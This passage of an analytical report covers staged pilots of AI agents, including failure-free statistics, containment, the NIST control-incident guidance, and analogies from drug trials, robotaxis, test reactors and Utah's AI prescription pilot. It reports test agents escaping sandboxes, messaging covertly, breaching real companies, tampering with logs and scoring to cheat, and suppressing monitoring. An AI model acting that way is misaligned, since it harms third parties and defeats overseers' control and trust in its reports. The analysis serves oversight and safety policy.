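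They begin with P, the probability, before the trial, that the system has no dangerous faults at all. Let k be the amount of future work as a multiple of the work already done, and let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the trial cleanly. The probability of no mishap in the future work is then

[P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)] / [P + (1 − P)x].

Nobody knows x, so they use the value that gives the lowest probability of no mishap. If P is 90% and the company wants to do five times as much work as before, that value is about 0.7, and the probability of no mishap is at least 94%. The table applies their results to the 20-firm pilot, assuming 10,000 clean tasks and a target of 95% confidence.

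| Further tasks | Multiple of the pilot | Required initial confidence that the agent has no dangerous faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 0.04 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 82% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 92% |
| 1 million | 100 | 95% |

The last row is a single day of general use. To be 95% confident of getting through that day, the company would need to have been about 95% confident before the pilot started, so the pilot would have added almost nothing to its confidence. A pilot adds much more confidence about a modest expansion.

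A jump in use also shortens the horizon in calendar time. A company that was 92% confident at the start could justify 50,000 more tasks, which would take the same 20 firms 300 days but only 72 minutes at a million tasks a day. If use grows at a steady rate instead, the horizon keeps lengthening, and with the same initial confidence, a year without mishaps supports about another year and a half.

The method works only if neither the system nor its use changes, and a single mishap destroys the confidence completely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer methods that carry over evidence from before a change if there is reason to believe the change was an improvement. The GPT-4o update shows how easily a developer can be wrong about whether a change is an improvement.

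The larger difficulty is estimating P, the chance that the system has no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues think a substantial P is plausible for very simple systems, such as a device that brakes when it detects an obstacle, but generally not for complex ones that rely on machine learning. For complex systems, they suggest a version of the argument that requires only confidence in a very low failure rate and works for short periods. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk about self-driving vehicles, objected that such arguments expose other road users to undue risk, and that phased deployments have the same problem. This objection is strongest when P is little more than a guess. To use the formula, though, the company must at least state its guess, so others can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

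The same three researchers, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, later considered what happens if the guess is wrong (*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, 2024). In one example, engineers are 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, but if they are mistaken it could fail as often as once in a thousand. The risk on the next use could then be about one in 100,000, because 1% of one in a thousand is far more than one in a billion. Failure-free use reduces this risk slowly. In another example, an assessor who is 80% sure of a rate of one in 100,000 needs 1,000 uses without a failure before accepting even one in 10,000.

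For a new agent, then, a claim of greater safety would barely change the risk in the first weeks of a pilot. The company would lower the risk more by reducing the chance that the claim is wrong, or by limiting the harm the agent could do if it is.

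## Containment: what keeps a trial within its bounds

A company that cannot yet show that its agent is safe can still use containment to limit the harm the agent could do. In 2026, containment failed at four of the largest AI developers during training and testing, not in customer pilots, and some of the developers took months to notice.

### Kinds of containment

The most familiar measure is limiting who may use the system. In the 20-firm example, the company would issue logins to named employees, check who they are, and forbid them by contract to share access.

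A limit on reach determines which computers, networks and files the agent can get to. Developers usually run risky tests in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer whose programs should not be able to affect anything outside it. (A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement and has nothing to do with this.)

A limit on actions determines what the agent may do with the things it can reach. It might be able to read invoices but not pay them, or need a person's approval before it emails a customer. Filters that block dangerous requests also limit actions, as does training a model to refuse them, though training is less dependable because it makes an action unlikely but not impossible. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* summarises advice that security agencies from the United States and four allies issued in May 2026. The agencies warned against giving an agent more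 access than its task needs, and told organisations to start with low-risk tasks.

The developer also has to protect the model's weights from theft. Anyone who copied them could run the model on other computers, where none of the developer's other limits would apply. This applies equally to a trial with one customer and a general release.

Finally, the company must be able to stop the system and repair any damage it has done. Stopping it is easier, since switching off an agent doesn't recall the emails it has sent. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and someone has to decide what to do with the system in the meantime.

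Containment depends on someone monitoring the system. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that operators who cannot observe why a system acted may misjudge how far the effects have spread and then shut down much more than necessary.

### Small trials, contained trials and reversible trials

A trial can be small without being contained. If one engineer runs one copy of a skilled hacking model on a computer with an open internet connection, the effects could reach almost anywhere.

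A contained trial can still do permanent damage. If an agent with access only to one law firm's archive deletes it, and the firm has no backup, the harm stays within the intended bounds but nobody can undo it. The allied agencies treated containment and reversibility as separate aims in their May guidance, which TinyFish quotes as putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency gains.

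### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could hack. It gave them very hard tasks in separate sandboxes, with no direct internet access and no approved way for agents on different tasks to communicate. OpenAI (2026) called this "a highly isolated environment". It also turned off the filters that protect its public products, because they would have hidden the models' full ability.

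The isolation had already failed in May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had found ways to leave messages for one another and, on 26 May, had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such warning signs or failed to act on them.

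In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the messages. Their teams fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests, but by 8 July agents had found new weaknesses and were on the internet again.

Over the following days the agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Greenblatt (2026), a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, writes in his summary of it that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unapproved message board. Within four hours they had a way to cheat on the whole set of tasks. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs. OpenAI says this gained them nothing, because its scoring program did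 not run the check they were trying to defeat.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company, and into four accounts on other services. From 13 to 19 July they turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

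OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company connected the activity to Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had detected the attack, contained it and announced it publicly. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

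The outside investigation examined the agents thoroughly but covered only a short period. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, while the version of the report on Redwood Research's website gives the scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the signs in May and most of the agents' week inside OpenAI's own network. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the report.

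The tests also gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up. A firm could accidentally create the same pressure in a pilot by giving an agent a job it had no legitimate way to finish, for example because nobody had provided a password.

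A few agents recognised that they were looking at an attack on a real company and took no part in it. One paused for the same reason but carried on after another agent posted "GO". A model's own restraint can therefore help with containment, but a company should not rely on it.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records and encourage other laboratories to do the same. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had entered the live systems of a real organisation. The tests were supposed to run in isolation against fictional targets. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, explains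 that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the machines connected to the internet, while the instructions told the models that they were in an offline simulation.

The earliest case dated from April. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its hacking tests the same day, and had identified the three cases by the next day. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. According to The State of AI, two of the three had not noticed anything.

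Three cases in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a pilot of 10,000 tasks would have about an 81% chance of producing no such case. The comparison is rough, because many of the test machines may have been properly isolated and the models had been told to hack something. But it suggests that a developer could run a pilot of that size, see nothing wrong, and still have a problem of this kind.

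TechRadar reports that Google's Gemini breached three companies in May and that Google took about four months to confirm it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to another ITPro report, which names one testing firm, Irregular, as the source of misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The OpenAI incident is presumably separate from the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI blames on previously unknown software flaws. A shared supplier can pass the same mistake to several developers, but it can also correct the mistake for all of them at once.

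The UK AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks built to be attacked. It had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models were getting better at long, multi-step attacks. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that these abilities carry over to real systems, so a good score on a practice network is also a reason to use stronger containment in the next test.

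| Case | What happened outside the test | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents entered Hugging Face's servers, an application at Modal and accounts elsewhere | 10 days from the first outside break-in to OpenAI's alert, and 54 from the first internet access |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Models entered live systems | Roughly three to four months from the earliest case to its discovery |
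| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | A model sent the police a fabricated tip | 72 days until discovery |
| OpenAI and the Australian government | Agents breached the Medicare portal | 84 days until OpenAI notified Australia |
| Google and three companies | Gemini breached them | About four months until Google confirmed it |

All but the first of these delays are longer than the 60-day pilot with 20 firms. The company could finish its trial, judge it a success and start selling the agent before it learned of a breach, much as investigators found stray rice in the food supply years after the field trials had ended. TechRadar's article adds that organisations typically keep security logs for only 90 days, so the evidence may be gone by the time a developer tells them to look for it.

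### Restricted access to Mythos Preview

Limits on who can use a model can also fail. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release “Careful Adoption” Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) mentioned reports of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview on 7 May, a month after Anthropic announced the model. This is a passing remark in a lawyers' briefing, so it is weak evidence about who got in and what they did.

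A leak would not be surprising, because a company that admits 50 firms to a trial also depends on the passwords, contractors and former employees of all 50. If each firm has a 1% chance of letting an outsider in during the trial, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with 20 firms, 40% with 50, and 87% with the 200 or so that reportedly had Mythos Preview by June.

An outsider who gets into a model with its usual safeguards can do little more than any customer. Unauthorized access matters more when limiting who can use the model is the main protection, as it is when a developer restricts a model because it is good at hacking. That developer therefore needs to monitor what each account does so that it can cut off a stolen one quickly.

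### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its tests. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by allowing its agents to enter other people's systems. It also alleges that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community, and that the danger outweighs the social value of the tests.

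Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint also refers to more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. OpenAI reported these incidents itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

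According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be picking on one company for a problem all the big AI developers have found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published and its stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

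The state wants the court to order OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its testing environments, to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to pay $2,500 for each violation. The court might count violations differently, but one for each of 80 incidents would bring only $200,000 in penalties, so the other orders would probably matter more.

The nuisance claim is also relevant to pilots because it concerns danger to the public, whether or not a product is on sale. If the court accepted it, a developer in California could be liable for a badly contained trial of any size, even one with no customers.

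### Review first, or repair the settings

Some people conclude from these failures that an independent reviewer should examine a trial before it starts. OpenAI had tested its sandbox and believed it worked. After the outage in July, the company made repairs, restarted the tests and lost control again almost at once. A developer that was wrong about its own containment twice in one summer may also be wrong when it says a pilot is contained.

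According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine incidents like this one and establish which safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the bad behaviour, and whether the planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. One of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

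Others think particular settings were wrong and engineers can correct them. Anthropic's three cases fit this view well, since the machines should not have been connected to the internet and someone could have checked. OpenAI's tests also give it some support. The company found that a model's rate of compromising infrastructure during the same hacking tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had not been running that kind of monitor on these tests.

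The claim about the monitor is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. The hundredfold reduction is more persuasive, but it is the company's own figure for one kind of task, and a rare failure can recur when an agent does millions of tasks.

On the evidence so far, faulty settings explain Anthropic's cases much better than OpenAI's. Closing the known holes at OpenAI did not help for long because the agents kept looking for others, and the company lists the models' training among the causes. It has since begun training models to stop when a task is impossible, and in November it agreed to let METR and three other organisations examine its systems from the inside. METR's work will include the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

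Both views imply that someone should check the containment before a trial begins, which might take an afternoon for a fault like Anthropic's. The views differ over whether someone also needs to find out beforehand how the model behaves when it is stuck, which takes much longer.

Requiring a full assessment before every pilot could create risks of its own, because the agents escaped during assessments. To measure a model's full hacking ability, testers remove its safeguards and give it a reason to attack something. That is probably more dangerous than an ordinary pilot with the safeguards on, unless the testers' containment is much better than the pilot's. A rule that required more of these tests would therefore also have to set standards for containing them.

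### What the October guidance asks for

The American government published voluntary standards of this kind on 16 October 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote them with the NSA and CISA, which helps protect civilian computer networks. The document calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because of an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov, tells agencies to use that term.

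The guidance is about "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break the operator's limits on its task or undermine human oversight. A near-miss is an event that could easily have become one. The advice already mentioned, to begin only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, is one of several things it asks for before a run starts. According to The Vanguard USA and National Law Review, an organisation should also:

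- define what each agent is supposed to do and where its boundary lies;
- give the agent only the access it needs, and route any network access through a monitored gateway that allows only listed destinations;
- restrict the ways an agent could copy model weights or run a model unobserved;
- have the means to block or terminate the agent quickly;
- have people and AI systems attack the controls and the monitors, using AI only where it could not harm critical systems;
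- make sure that agents cannot interfere with the monitoring, and plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its bounds.

Organisations should design containment on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This is more pessimistic than what OpenAI or Anthropic assumed in the spring.

Before resuming a trial after an incident, the organisation should rebuild the system from versions it has verified and repair or report the flaws the agent used. It should confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work, and that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. It should also record the decision to resume and the remaining risk.

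The replay would have helped OpenAI in July only if the people restarting the tests had understood what happened. They knew about the outage but not about the messages between agents, so they might have replayed the wrong events. The guidance partly covers this by telling organisations to preserve evidence and to investigate similar agents before they resume.

The agencies' document fits customer pilots less well. They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, and say only that it may also apply to those that deploy them. Its definition of a control incident also excludes actions caused by an attacker. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read. An agent that reads the email of 20 firms would be an obvious target, and if such an email caused it to send out a firm's files, the event would fall outside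 the definition.

TechRadar's article also objects that the guidance does little for victims. The guidance asks developers to notify the organisations their agents have affected, but to revoke only the credentials under their own control. An affected firm has to find and cancel any other access the agent obtained, and look for anything it left behind.

One risk assessment may cover several runs, which would reduce costs for a company running a series of similar pilots. But if the company gave the agent a new tool or network connection between pilots, it would be relying on an assessment of a system with narrower limits.

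## Moving from one stage to the next: drugs, self-driving cars, reactors and AI

When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026, the people handling the outage did not know that its agents had been exchanging messages. One way to catch such mistakes is a stage gate, a decision point at which a trial needs specified evidence before it may continue or grow. To work, a gate needs a criterion, someone with the authority to judge whether the trial has met it, and a consequence if it has not, such as stopping or shrinking the trial.

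When the company designs the 20-firm pilot, it also needs to decide whether the agent switches off or keeps running by default if no one makes a decision on day 60, for example because the responsible manager is on holiday.

### Drugs

To test a new drug on people in the United States, a sponsor (usually a company) applies to the FDA. The application describes how the sponsor makes the drug, the planned trial, and the laboratory evidence that the proposed doses are reasonably safe. That evidence has traditionally come from animals, but since 2022 federal law has also accepted other methods, such as tests on human cells. Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*, nobody may give the drug to a person until the application takes effect. It takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency allows an earlier start or imposes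 a clinical hold, an order not to proceed. An ethics committee must also approve the trial.

The FDA can also put a trial on hold after it has begun. Some people wanted the agency to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals before imposing most holds, but the FDA defended its faster procedure, arguing that reviewers have little time to decide whether a study should start or continue.

Trials then usually go through three phases. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, gives the usual number of people in each phase, including 20 to 80 in phase 1. The last column applies the 3/n rule to a trial in which nobody has a serious reaction.

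| Phase | Usual number of people | Main purpose | Highest rate of serious reactions still consistent with a clean trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 to 80 | Find safe doses and see how the body handles the drug | About 4% with 80 people |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Look for signs that it works, and for common side effects | About 1% with 300 people |
| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Weigh its benefits against its risks | About 0.1% with 3,000 people |

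The FDA asks for more information as the phases advance. In phase 1 it mainly considers whether the volunteers will be safe, and later it also considers whether the trial is designed well enough to answer the research question. But a sponsor does not need the FDA's permission to move from one phase to the next. The sponsor sends the agency the plan for the new trial and can begin once an ethics committee has approved the plan, without another 30-day wait. Many sponsors consult the FDA before phase 3 anyway, because the agency will later decide whether the results justify selling the drug. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market.

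Sponsors of large drug trials often appoint an independent committee to review the results while the trial is running. The committee can see which patients got the drug, though the company's own staff usually cannot, and it recommends stopping the trial if the drug is clearly harming people or clearly working.

The FDA's environmental regulations have long included a categorical exclusion that lets drug trials of any size go ahead without an environmental review. For general sale, one exclusion applies if the company expects the drug's active ingredient to enter rivers and other waters at less than one part per billion. A trial that skips the environmental review still faces a safety review before the first volunteer takes a dose.

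### TGN1412

In March 2006 a trial on eight healthy volunteers in London went badly wrong after regulators had approved it. The German company TeGenero had developed the drug, TGN1412, as a possible treatment for leukaemia and arthritis. It was an antibody that activates the immune system's T cells. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so the trial began at 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a dose 500 times smaller. Two volunteers got a placebo. The other six received the drug about ten minutes apart, and within about 90 minutes their immune systems were releasing large amounts of signalling molecules. All six went into intensive care with failing organs. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

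The trial gave the antibody to only six people, one dose each, in a hospital. The large safety margin depended on the monkeys reacting as humans do. Researchers later found that the monkeys lacked the antibody's target on the kind of T cell that had probably caused the reaction.

The British government asked a group of experts, led by Gordon Duff, what should change. For risky new medicines, the group recommended starting from the smallest dose likely to have any effect in humans, instead of working down from the largest dose that animals tolerate. At 0.1 milligrams, TGN1412 probably occupied about 90% of its targets at once. The group also recommended giving the drug to one person and waiting before treating the next. European regulators adopted both ideas in a 2007 guideline.

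Even in the smallest trial, waiting between participants gives researchers a chance to check for harm before continuing. If they had waited a day between the first two volunteers, probably only one man would have been injured instead of six. The company piloting its agent with 20 firms could easily do the same by connecting it to a single firm for the first week.

That would not help with harms that take longer to appear. In a 2016 trial in Rennes, France, volunteers took daily doses of a new painkiller. One of them went to hospital on the evening of the fifth day, and staff gave the rest of his group their next dose the following morning. He died, and several of the others had neurological symptoms. The European guideline, revised in 2017, tells sponsors to write down beforehand what will make them stop.

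### California's permits for self-driving cars

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. A company that is only testing cannot sell rides, so charging customers is a much clearer sign that testing has ended than it is in AI.

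To get a deployment permit, a company has to certify that it has tested its cars in the conditions where it will use them and supply a record of those tests. It has also had to report collisions and how often the automated system disengaged during testing. The permit limits how the company can use the cars. Cruise, mostly owned by General Motors, received a permit in 2021 to operate in parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles an hour and not in heavy rain or fog. It needed further approval to operate outside those limits.

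Cruise got its largest expansion in August 2023, when the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. City officials had objected that the cars were getting in the way of fire crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated, to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, and Cruise agreed. The option to shrink the service was useful because a regulator that could only permit or forbid it might have hesitated to act on one crash.

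### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. The DMV later said that Cruise had shown only the video up to the first stop, that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, and that it did not get the full recording until 13 October. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the whole video to regulators but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

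On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, citing the danger and the misrepresentation. It left in place the permit for testing with a safety driver, so Cruise went back two stages. Cruise stopped driverless operations in other states within days, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

The regulator had the power to stop the trial but took three weeks to use it, because the operator held the best evidence. The regulator had some other sources, since the crash happened on a public street and another agency was also investigating. If an AI agent sent a damaging email from inside one of 20 private firms, a regulator would have fewer ways of finding out.

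In 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would add a minimum distance to each stage, 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would show, at 95% confidence, only that a car crashes less than about once every 17,000 miles, and human drivers crash far less often than that. The minimum would therefore mainly keep out companies that had barely begun testing. A 2024 state law also allows police, from July 2026, to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks traffic law.

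The federal government has no comparable approval step. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall afterwards. Since 2021, the agency has also required reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. A company that wants to depart from the standards, for example by leaving out the steering wheel, has to apply for an exemption, which has normally covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year.

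### Gates for test reactors

The Department of Energy's Reactor Pilot Program, which began in 2025, is a recent attempt to make the checks between stages faster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an independent agency, licenses commercial reactors. The Department of Energy can itself authorise reactors for research and demonstration, and a May 2025 executive order directed it to use this power for private companies. In August 2025 the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies, which pay all their own costs.

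Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a non-profit that promotes nuclear energy, describes the standard the department uses. It has four gates:

1. The company and the department sign a contract and agree on the basis for the safety design.
2. With about half the design complete, the company submits a preliminary safety analysis.
3. With the whole design complete, it submits the final safety analysis and the technical limits for operating the reactor.
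4. The department reviews whether the reactor and its staff are ready, and then approves startup.

The department has 45 days for each of the main safety documents. A company may start construction as early as the law allows, but it cannot add a significant amount of nuclear fuel before passing the last gate. It makes sense to put the strictest check there, because a reactor without fuel poses little nuclear danger. The equivalent point in an agent pilot is probably when the company first connects the agent to live systems, no matter how long the agent has worked on copies.

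The company must show that its reactor is safe, and it may propose its own technical standards for the department to approve. The department's *5 Fast Facts about DOE Reactor Authorization* (2026) says that the new process has 11 steps before construction instead of 17, and that it is fundamentally similar to the NRC's in reactor safeguards and security. NRC staff can join the reviews, but any technical disagreements they have while on loan to the department go through its procedure instead of the NRC's.

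The executive order also set a goal for the department judging the reactors' safety: three test reactors were to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026, the country's 250th anniversary. That goal gave the department a reason to judge safety analyses leniently. The FDA has no comparable quota for drugs.

### What the reactors had shown by late 2026

Antares Nuclear's Mark-0 reached criticality on 4 June, Valar Atomics' Ward 250 on 18 June, Deployable Energy's Unity on 30 June and Aalo Atomics' reactor on 4 July. Oklo's Groves-1 followed on 5 August. This was faster than the energy secretary had expected in late 2025, when he said that only one or two might make the deadline. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counts seven new designs for the year by adding two experiments outside the pilot, at a federal research centre in Nevada.

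The Department of Energy (2026) declared the goal met with Unity. But its programme page describes the goal as three reactors "located outside of the national laboratories", and the Antares and Aalo reactors are both at Idaho National Laboratory, so at most two of the four that met the deadline were outside. The difference matters little for safety, and a laboratory may even be the better site. Still, officials applied a looser criterion than the published one, which is easy to do when the same agency sets the criterion and judges whether it has been met.

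The tests were also modest. New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* explains that a zero-power test like Mark-0's checks the physics models, the shape of the core and the control rods without producing much heat or needing coolant to flow. It provides little evidence about whether the cooling works. Antares has since dismantled Mark-0 and plans to run its successor at full electrical power for six months in 2027. A low-power test is a good early stage because the hazard is small and a wrong physics model would show up at once, as long as nobody treats a reactor that has gone critical as a proven design.

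Other projects are moving to harder tests. In late October the department approved the final safety analysis for Radiant's one-megawatt Kaleidos, the first such approval to cover full power. On 19 November Radiant said it was in the readiness review, with fuel loading next and then a five-phase test campaign ending with the equivalent of 60 days at full power. According to The Vanguard USA's *Last Energy's Texas pilot reactor clears DOE safety analysis*, Last Energy's pilot uses the same full-scale core as the 20-megawatt plant the company intends to sell.

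Commercial sale still requires NRC approval, but the pilots now count for more in the NRC's review. In October 2025 the NRC and the Department of Energy agreed to create a faster route for designs the department had already authorised and tested. The NRC would focus on new issues, such as design changes, and would not revisit risks the department had already addressed. A year later the NRC finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants use analyses and test data from government-authorised demonstrations, as Patel (2026) reports in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*.

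Reusing test data saves money and should make licensing better informed. Reusing the department's conclusions is riskier, because a lenient judgement made for a small test could then carry over to a fleet of reactors. The same risk arises when a company lets one assessment of an AI model cover every later product.

### The environmental exclusion for reactors

In February 2026 the Department of Energy excluded advanced reactors from detailed environmental review if they meet two conditions, set out in its *Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2026). The project's design, fuel and operating plans must sufficiently reduce the risk that a release of radioactive or hazardous material would cause harm beyond the site, and the company must show that it can manage the waste within the rules. Officials also check for extraordinary circumstances, as with other categorical exclusions.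 The exclusion took effect the day it was published, before the department had received comments on it.

The department's exclusion for small pilot projects generally limits them to two years and does not cover large demonstrations. The reactor exclusion has no limit on size or time. It covers operation, reauthorisation and decommissioning, and one project can include several reactors. The department acknowledged that past advanced reactor projects had been only for experiments, tests and demonstrations, but argued that the same safety features justified applying the exclusion to reactors built for power and industry.

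According to EIN Presswire's *Whitehouse Files Comment on Department of Energy's Ill-Conceived "Categorical Exclusion"*, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse objected that a project could run for decades under this exclusion. He also called the reasoning circular, because it treats untested designs as safe on the grounds that they are advanced reactors. In KIOS's *The Trump Administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026), Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, says that the exclusion is appropriate for some of the reactors and that earlier ones built by the department had no significant environmental effects. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists counters that the new designs differ from those earlier ones and have existed mainly on paper.

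I find Lyman's point stronger for the reactors that will run at full power than for the zero-power tests. A reactor that has barely produced heat holds few of the radioactive products that make an accident dangerous, whereas one that has run for months holds many. The first condition mentions the potential inventory of these products, so officials could use it to tell the two apart, but the department gives no figure. NPR had reported a few days earlier that officials had secretly rewritten the internal safety, security and environmental rules for these reactors, in places changing "must" to "may". The remaining safety gates have no public environmental study behind them, so their firmness matters more.

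### Utah's automated prescriptions

Utah's trial of automated prescription renewals is one of the few AI pilots with a published condition for moving to the next stage. Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs a system that checks a patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions, and either renews the prescription or refers the case to a doctor. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not let AI programs handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene.

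Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a trial in which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. After that, the system handles renewals in that class by itself, though it still refers uncertain cases. The trial covers 190 common medicines and excludes pain drugs, drugs for attention disorders, and injections. Counting each class separately is sensible because a system that handles blood pressure pills well may not do as well with antidepressants.

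But 250 is a number of cases, and Becker's mentions no error rate that the system has to stay below. Even 250 perfect renewals would be consistent with a true error rate of about 1.2%. The state later published results for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, and they were not perfect. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Out of 1,000 requests, that works out as follows:

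| What the system did | Requests | What the reviewing doctor thought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended renewal | 655 | Agreed |
| Recommended renewal | 65 | Wanted more information first, such as laboratory results |
| Referred to a doctor | 193 | Agreed that a doctor was needed |
| Referred to a doctor | 87 | Found the referral overcautious |

If the system had worked alone, the 65 patients in the second row would have received their medicine without the extra check. Most would probably have come to no harm, because they were already taking the drug. The company had told regulators beforehand that its system matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. The trial found more disagreement than that test had suggested, though the figures are not directly comparable because the tasks were different.

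The doctors also judged the renewals on information the system had gathered, so they could notice a missing laboratory result but were less likely to notice a symptom the system never asked about. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, points out in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that patients who come in for a renewal sometimes mention a headache or a rash, and a clinician then works out whether the drug is causing it. A better check would have had doctors interview a sample of the patients.

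Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the trial only after the state had signed the agreement, and in April it asked for the trial to be suspended. The state's AI policy office replied that the trial was still in its first phase, with doctors reviewing every recommendation, and that the system could not start new prescriptions or change treatment. That is a fair answer about the risk to patients at the time, but it does not address the step to unsupervised renewals, where the board's objection is strongest. The board also has no power to block that step, as the FDA could in a drug trial.

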